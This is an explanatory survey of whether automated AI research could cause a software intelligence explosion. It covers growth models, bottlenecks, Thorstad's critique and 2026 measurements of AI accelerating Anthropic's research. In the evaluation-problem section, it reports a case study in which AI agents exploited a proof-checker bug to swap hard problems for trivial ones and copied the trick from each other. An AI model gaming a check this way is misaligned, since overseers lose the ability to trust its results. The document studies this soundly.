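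Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that returns could well be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) built on that work, adjusting the historical evidence for shortages of computing power and for AI becoming smarter over time. It estimated r at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance of at least an initial acceleration at about 60%. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 study as Epoch AI's estimates, so they are weaker support for an r above 1 than they may seem.

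If λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about two years at the top of the 0.4 to 3.6 range and 132 years at the bottom. At the two central estimates, they take 47 months (Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2) and 84 months (Stockfish's 0.83).

The equation itself may also fail when AI takes over the research. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply research labour many times over within a few years. With infinitely many researchers, the equation gives infinite progress at once, but Ho and Whitfill point out that the researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill propose experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much progress each makes.

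Automating research could have a large effect even if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden distinguish the initial jump in speed, when AI takes over the research, from whether progress then speeds up or slows down. They estimate that this jump would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. If r were 0.9, progress would gradually slow from that new speed, but it might remain much faster than today's for years.

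### Growth that never reaches infinity

When the exponent is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the example with exponent 1.2, A would reach infinity after about 46 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects it to happen literally. Most treat it, as Solomonoff did, as a sign that the equation stops being accurate before that point.

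Ord's first correction to the usual model is that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, which is called a singularity. In the standard equation, a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to a fixed power of A, so any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth is still faster than exponential, but there is no singularity. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others make more discoveries to build on.

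If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the reductions get smaller. Suppose A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes six months. The second takes 3.5 months, the third 2.5 and the tenth about 0.8. The doubling times add up to infinity, so A is finite at every date.

The A × log(A) curve still grows fast. Its first ten doublings take 21 months, compared with 35 for the curve with exponent 1.2. By month 46, when the exponent-1.2 curve reaches infinity, the A × log(A) curve has doubled about 210 times, which is no more physically plausible than infinity. Despite their mathematical difference, the two curves would give a government much the same problem.

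In the standard model, A × log(A) is a narrow special case, and even A × log(A)² produces a singularity. Ord's second correction makes growth without a singularity much more likely. Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain in A immediately sped up the search for the next one. In practice, laboratories must train, test and deploy a model before the model can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

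If the generation time never falls below some minimum, there can be no singularity, however large the gain in each generation, because only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose A starts at 1 and each six-month generation adds A² to it. A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million after two and a half years. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after six months.

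A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, but the total for rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any limit, even though these rounds also shrink towards zero. A also has to grow without bound, but adding the same amount in every round is enough. The sketch by Yudkowsky that Hanson criticised in 1998 relies on shrinking rounds, because each doubling of computer speed halves the time until the next.

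Eth and Davidson considered a software process in which each AI system slightly speeds up the training of the next. They did not suggest that this could go on forever, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the time between generations arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement can already take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. But rewriting the scaffold without changing the model would probably soon stop helping.

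Burtsev found a similar limit in his model, which includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. More research effort speeds up self-amplification only up to a point, after which the delay limits the speed. For example, if each gain leads to another twice as large in the next development cycle, the gains can double at most once per cycle. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

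If generation times have a minimum, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Growth would start out exponential, at the pace human researchers can manage, then accelerate as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, and then level off as the system approaches some limit. The second exponential phase could still be extremely fast. If each generation took a week and doubled software efficiency, efficiency would rise about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

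These results also make it hard to recognise an explosion while it is happening. Ord points out that some measure of AI could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on forever without producing a singularity, although under the standard model those first three months would imply that one was coming. An r above 1 over the past few years is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but r could fall later. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which they could presumably measure more easily than λ or β.

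### More researchers or smarter ones

In the growth equation, A is efficiency, so a rise in A means more AI researchers for the same computing power, but not smarter ones. Ord therefore says the equation describes an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. This is a serious gap in the study of takeoff, because takeoff ends in superintelligence. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's barely coherent language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

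Ord thinks the model can still give a rough lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers who could make themselves smarter would do so whenever that was more useful than making themselves cheaper to run. That seems right about the choices available to them, but r for intelligence could still be lower than the estimates of r for efficiency. Ho and Whitfill note that smarter researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, which would raise r, but that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it.

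Even unlimited efficiency might not be enough to produce superintelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that in fields without such checks, performance might level off however much computing power is available.

Some measures of ability could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, the average time between its failures would become infinite, but its success rate would only have reached 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but an AI that achieved it might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples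 or coming up with new ideas.

### Feedback through chips

So far we have treated the computing power C as fixed or as growing for reasons unrelated to AI's work, but AI could also help to increase it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs chips that can each do more computing. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories to produce more chips.

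The software loop raises A, while the two chip loops raise C. All three extend work that people already do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. Most of this growth currently comes from spending and software rather than better chips.

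Self-reinforcing growth is easier when several feedback loops run together. If r is 0.83, for instance, software alone can't sustain an acceleration, but a steady increase in chips could make up the difference. For this reason, Epoch AI considers the conditions for runaway growth much stricter for software alone than for software and hardware combined.

The loops also differ greatly in how long each cycle takes. Ord estimates that better methods for a model's main round of training take months to develop, while replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. AI might shorten both, but someone would still have to build and install the new machines. An explosion soon after AI took over AI research would therefore probably start in software. It could happen inside one company and go largely unnoticed, whereas one that depended on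 new chip factories would involve many companies and be hard to hide.

### Routes that don't need self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: recursive self-improvement, scaling up AGI, finding a new approach to AI, and combining many AI systems into a collective. Several could happen at once, and AI that did its own research would probably speed up the other three. But each of those three could also happen with people still doing most of the research, and each faces its own obstacles.

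Scaling means giving AGI more computing power, both for training and for thinking through each problem. If effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, it would rise by a factor of ten billion. That could make AI vastly more capable or only somewhat better. Genewein and colleagues point out that if ability rises in proportion to effective computing power, it will also grow exponentially. If each equal step in ability instead takes ten times as much computing power as the last, progress will be slow and steady.

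A paradigm shift would be a new method that works much better than today's neural networks or the ways companies train them. It is the hardest route to forecast, because nobody can extrapolate from a discovery that hasn't happened. It could also restart a takeoff that had stalled at the limits of an older method, and human researchers, rather than AI, might discover the new method.

The collective route relies on AI being easy to copy. A company that could afford to run one AGI today might later be able to run thousands, each with its own task. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment in chips stopped growing, better hardware and software would cut the cost of a given AI workload by at least three-quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

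Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. A big enough collective of AIs could meet that standard even if no member was smarter than a human expert, though it might not meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, which required a single intellect.

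## What could slow or stop takeoff

Anything that slows takeoff must slow some part of the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides this loop into two steps. First, a company uses better algorithms, data and computing power to train a more capable AI. Then that AI looks for still better algorithms, which takes more computing power to run the AI and test its ideas, and human labour for any research the AI can't do. If one of these inputs runs short, the loop weakens even when the others are plentiful.

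Genewein and colleagues list the most plausible obstacles on each of their four routes to superintelligence:

| Obstacle | What it slows | Routes most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for experiments and training runs | Testing ideas, building successors | Self-improvement |
| Shortage of data | Training | Scaling, self-improvement |
| Ceiling of today's methods | Training | Scaling |
| Lack of tests for superhuman ability | Choosing between designs | Scaling, self-improvement |
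| Ideas getting harder to find | Research | New approaches to AI |
| Shortage of chips, power and money | Anything that needs computing | Scaling, collectives, self-improvement |
| Difficulty of coordinating large groups | Joint work by many AIs | Collectives |

An obstacle on one route to superintelligence may leave another open. If individual models stopped improving, for example, a company could still run more of them together.

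### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs both people or AIs to design experiments and chips to run them on. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. If a thousand extra AI researchers could get by with few experiments by designing each one more carefully, labour would be a substitute for computing. If every idea needed a large test, the two would be complements, and the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

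Work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 of them but not the other 10. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, about 5 times as fast overall. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would still take 10 days, so the total speed-up can't exceed ten times. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) applies the same arithmetic to the parts of an algorithm and concludes that one hard-to-improve component can hold up self-improvement.

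This limit still allows a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of research into one. If the tasks only humans can do fell from 10% of the work to 5%, the limit would double to twenty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI takes over more of these tasks as it becomes more capable. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't be used to judge whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion.

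Most work is less rigid than the 100-day project. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The next table shows how total research effort changes if labour grows while computing power stays fixed, with the two inputs given equal weight.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
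|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Upper limit | 2 | 16 | none | none |

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labour with computing should respond by buying far more computing per employee, and these companies did. The estimate was 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes.

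Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, so they probably couldn't easily replace these experiments with more researchers. This time, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

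The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur, as in the growth equation. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating without limit only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

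Both estimates are shaky because they rest on 27 observations, one per company per year, and on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second analysis, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, which would make the inputs complements, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

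If σ is close to 1, it may not matter much for takeoff whether it is above or below 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level, and getting anywhere near that cap would take an enormous amount of labour. If σ were near zero, however, a software-only explosion would hardly get started.

The best objection to the second estimate is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the computing power predicts what will happen at full size, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model, and a fixed advantage doesn't change their conclusion. But if AI kept getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips. Choosing experiments better would help in much the same way.

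It is unclear how far small experiments can replace large ones, because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. Genewein and colleagues also raise the opposite problem, that people may recognise the value of a new approach only after someone has paid to try it at scale. A shortage of computing power for experiments could therefore prevent a software-only intelligence explosion. But as long as companies keep adding chips, the shortage seems more likely to slow takeoff than to stop it.

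### Waiting for results

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but experiments that depend on earlier results must still run in order. Successive models must also be trained in order if each helps design the next. If training takes three months, there can be at most four new models a year, however fast the AI thinks between runs. If each model doubled software efficiency, efficiency would still rise sixteenfold a year, compared with the roughly threefold rise that Genewein and colleagues give for recent progress.

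Laboratories could spend less time on training runs by stopping unpromising ones early or improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Physical experiments are harder to speed up because chemical reactions take time, and a new chip design can't be used until a factory has made the chips. Simulation can replace some of this work, but Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate a novel organism or a complex weather system precisely over long periods.

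This constraint would probably slow takeoff only slightly while AI was improving its own software, and more once further progress depended on new hardware or discoveries about the physical world. It would lengthen takeoff rather than prevent it, since growth can be very fast even if each generation takes some minimum time.

### Running out of data

Companies have trained language models on much of the high-quality text that people have written, and demand for training text is growing faster than people write it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Video and other media would extend the supply of training data, though probably not for long if humans had to produce all the data.

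AI can generate plenty of text for training, but training a model on its own unfiltered output may stop it improving or even make it worse. A more promising method is to use extra computing power to produce better answers than the model would normally give, then train the next model on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way. It searched through possible moves, learned to choose the better ones with less searching, and then used what it had learned to guide the next search.

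AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself because the rules of the game determine who wins. Where no computer can check the answer, as with a legal strategy or a theory of history, an AI that generates its own training data could fill it with persuasive mistakes. Simulated environments help where someone can build a good simulator. For example, DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a huge range of automatically generated tasks.

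Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data might slow takeoff without stopping it, if companies can increase the production of synthetic data along with the rest of their computing. That seems plausible, although producing the data would leave less computing power for everything else. The most likely result is a longer and more uneven takeoff, with AI moving furthest ahead in subjects where a computer can check its work. If superintelligence also requires broad ability in other subjects, a shortage of reliable data could stop AI from reaching it.

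### Research judgement

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected that having the ideas would be harder for AI.

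Two interviewees thought the real difficulty was recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce plenty of them. A doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre, a few are enormously valuable, and AI models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the valuable ones.

AI has improved a lot since those interviews. Genewein and colleagues mention one batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. This is evidence that AI can do more than carry out instructions. But a computer can check each attempted proof quickly, whereas testing a new way of training large models might take months and a large share of a company's chips.

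An AI with poor judgement about which research ideas to try could compensate by trying more of them, but that would worsen the shortage of computing. If a good human researcher's ideas work one time in ten and an AI's work one time in a hundred, the AI needs ten times as many experiments for each success. People could instead keep choosing the experiments, but then the speed of the research loop would depend on how fast they could choose. Either arrangement slows takeoff until the AI's judgement catches up.

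A related difficulty is telling whether a new AI is better than its predecessor. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents warned the rest and eventually staged a boycott.

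A laboratory that used such a checker to choose its next model could end up selecting for skill at cheating. Once models surpass human ability, people may also be unable to grade the answers themselves. AI could write new tests and watch for cheating, or a laboratory could judge its models by their scientific discoveries, but discoveries come too rarely to guide frequent decisions. Genewein and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. It seems to be the obstacle most likely to stop self-improvement entirely, because the process could keep producing new systems without making them any better.

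They also discuss a more speculative limit, the abstraction barrier. On this hypothesis, AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw experience. They think a modern model trained only on the science known before Newton would be very unlikely to reach general relativity.

The example is a good reason to think that AI needs experiments as well as text, but a weak reason to think that AI could never form new concepts. Newton also started with pre-Newtonian science, and later physicists needed many observations that he didn't have. Genewein and colleagues think that a large collective of human-level AIs might still become superintelligent even if the barrier were real.

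### Ideas getting harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. Thorstad gives the example of American drug approvals, which fell from more than 40 per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than in whoever studies it.

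Genewein and colleagues reply that AI labour is much easier to expand than human labour. Training eighteen times as many human experts takes many years, but a company might run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work. This helps only temporarily, because the company can move its existing chips to research just once.

Under Moore's law, doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If research labour had grown in proportion to that number, as it might have if computers had been doing the research, it would have far outpaced the eighteenfold increase in difficulty. This doesn't prove that automated research would accelerate, because chip research also needs factories and equipment. But the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself show that progress would slow. For that,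 difficulty has to grow faster than research effort, which is the same comparison that r measures.

Where new ideas get harder to find, each improvement takes longer than the last, and takeoff slows. It stops only if the remaining ideas are too hard to be worth finding or none are left. Genewein and colleagues connect this obstacle mainly with new approaches to AI, but it would slow self-improvement for the same reason.

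### Chips, power and coordination

Investment in computing hardware has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply spending nearly 10,000-fold, so growth has to slow unless AI earns extraordinary sums. Growth also requires electricity, sites for data centres and raw materials. As companies add chips, moving data between them can take longer than the calculations.

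Individual chips can't improve forever either. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes overheating harder to avoid, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars.

The scaling route is the most exposed to these limits, but collectives are exposed too, because twice as many AIs need roughly twice as much computing power. Better algorithms are the obvious way around these limits, since a self-improvement loop that runs mostly on software advances would need fewer new chips. But much of the recent progress in algorithms came while companies were rapidly increasing their research computing, so that progress might slow when chips become scarce.

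Physical limits will eventually end growth in AI ability, but there is no good reason to think they will do so just above human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a tiny fraction of what a data centre uses. Limits on chips and power are therefore more likely to slow takeoff, or to end growth somewhere beyond superintelligence, than to prevent superintelligence.

Collectives also have to coordinate. As a group grows, its members may spend more of their time dividing up tasks and checking one another's work. AI groups have some advantages over human ones, since copies of one model may share the same goals and an AI manager could communicate directly with every worker. Nobody yet knows how far these advantages would make up for the time lost to coordination, but poor coordination would affect only the collective route to superintelligence.

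People could also slow takeoff deliberately, whichever route it takes. Genewein and colleagues suggest that accidents or a public backlash might lead governments to restrict research on AI as well as its use. Competition is the main pressure against such restrictions, since a country that held back alone might fear losing economic or military power to its rivals. A restriction on every leading developer could prevent takeoff for as long as it lasted, but a restriction on only some of them might just change which developer reached superintelligence first.

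### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad combines several of these obstacles in a broader argument against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this claim extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

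Thorstad argues that even strong evidence of acceleration today would not be enough to show that AI will reach superintelligence, because growth would have to keep accelerating through many more rounds of improvement. He compares AI with the human population, which grew faster and faster for a long time. A 1960 model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

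Thorstad finds the philosophical arguments for the hypothesis too weak to meet this burden. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers will always produce proportionately more intelligent systems, citing how much more the computing pioneer Alan Turing achieved than an average person would have. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He accepts Bostrom's suggestion that the first simulated human brain might improve rapidly at first, but sees no reason to think this would last.

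Thorstad's final objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This pattern depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

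He also challenged defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, and some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed cited it as a sign of progress towards automated research. But it is an imperfect answer, because a system that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

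Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to critics such as Thorstad in a paper introduced in the forum post *rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than the strong version but nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using a new growth model and evidence on the returns to machine-learning research.

A commenter on the post objected that running twice as many AI researchers might not double the research, because the AIs would be identical clones, whereas each human researcher brings new ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a single talented engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that kept hiring humans would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter granted that a couple of copies might each add about as much as the original, but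 said that a company staffed entirely by copies would share the engineer's blind spots and suffer from groupthink. That seems right, and with a million copies the shared blind spots could matter a great deal.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between the two sides, judging the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments fit that position well, because they are much stronger against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude than against a tenfold acceleration that lasts a few years. Likewise, the population example is good evidence that accelerating growth eventually ends, but it doesn't show whether AI would reach superintelligence first.

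## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

AI already helps companies do AI research, but published figures for the speed-up range from 1.1 times to 12 times. Much of that spread exists because people measure different things. Some measure the share of the work that AI does, such as the percentage of code it writes. Others measure how much more each researcher gets done, or how fast a company's models improve. None of these figures shows whether AI's help alone would keep progress accelerating if the company stopped adding chips and people.

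AI can write most of a company's code while speeding up its research only a little. Suppose the company's researchers spend half their time coding, and AI starts to write 80% of their code. They still have to explain what they want and check the result, so coding takes half as long as it used to. A week's work now takes three-quarters of a week, which makes them 1.33 times as productive. Research speeds up by less than that because it also needs computing power. If labour has a one-third weight in research input, the share that Ho and Whitfill's figures leave for staff, research goes 1.33^(1/3) times as fast, a gain of about 10%.

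### What the companies measure

Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after filing to go public. Even if the figure is exact, it doesn't show how much human work remains, since people may still decide what to build and check the AI's code.

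In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Rating errors probably don't explain all of such a steep rise, but the work Claude leads could be the easiest part of the research.

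OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours. A finished eight-hour task saves less than eight hours if someone has to watch for when the AI needs help.

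The most quoted figure for individual productivity is that Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

METR's Kwa (2026) argued that the eightfold figure still implies a large gain. If a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, all the standard economic models he tried showed coding agents alone more than doubling each researcher's output. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed. A simple model shows why output could grow much less than the amount of code. If coding has a one-third weight in a researcher's output, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or two, times the output. The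 weak point in Kwa's argument is the assumption about quality and conciseness, because AI often writes longer code than a person would and, according to The Decoder, Anthropic found Claude's code somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025.

Companies also survey their staff. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, raised their output, and the median answer was fourfold. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May review, METR (2026) argued that an earlier survey, which Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, was little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

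Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets "four times as productive" strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking as well as while coding. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives much lower outside estimates for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a speed-up of about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later.

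People also report smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work instead of their output. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. An engineer who uses AI to make ten charts instead of one raises her output tenfold, but the value of her work rises by less because she would have made the most useful chart anyway.

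### METR's investigation at Anthropic

All these figures describe AI's effect on tasks or people, so they don't show whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. To find that out, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, looked at the models themselves, including unreleased ones.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staff numbers, estimates of how much its algorithms had improved, and forecasts for a future model. It held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

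The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

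| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, released and unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) |

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimates vary widely across analyses and dropped to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered two explanations for the drop. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

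The estimate depends heavily on whether the newest models are included. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress.

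METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% means a pace of 2 would have been about 1.2 without AI, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9, because nobody could observe the same company working without AI.

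Nearly all of this speedup came from AI assisting people. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. If METR is right, the pace of progress doubled before AI could replace the researchers, and therefore before the AI Futures Project's research milestone for the start of takeoff.

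The report's largest and least reliable figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, where employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the whole company.

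A twelvefold rise in productivity would still be consistent with a doubling of progress, however. If labour has a weight of one-third, 12 times the labour produces 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times the research. If the true rise in productivity is fourfold, the result is about 1.6 times the research. Neither calculation is precise enough to confirm METR's estimate, particularly since much of AI's progress comes from larger training runs, which extra research labour doesn't directly enlarge.

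### How far to trust the doubling

The index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. AI companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on open-ended ones, so progress on them may overstate general progress. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, which makes it harder to tell how much better one model is than the next.

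METR thought Anthropic might have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case part of the doubling would be a return to normal. It also thought its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further very recently and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report, which was about 100 pages long. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and the details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

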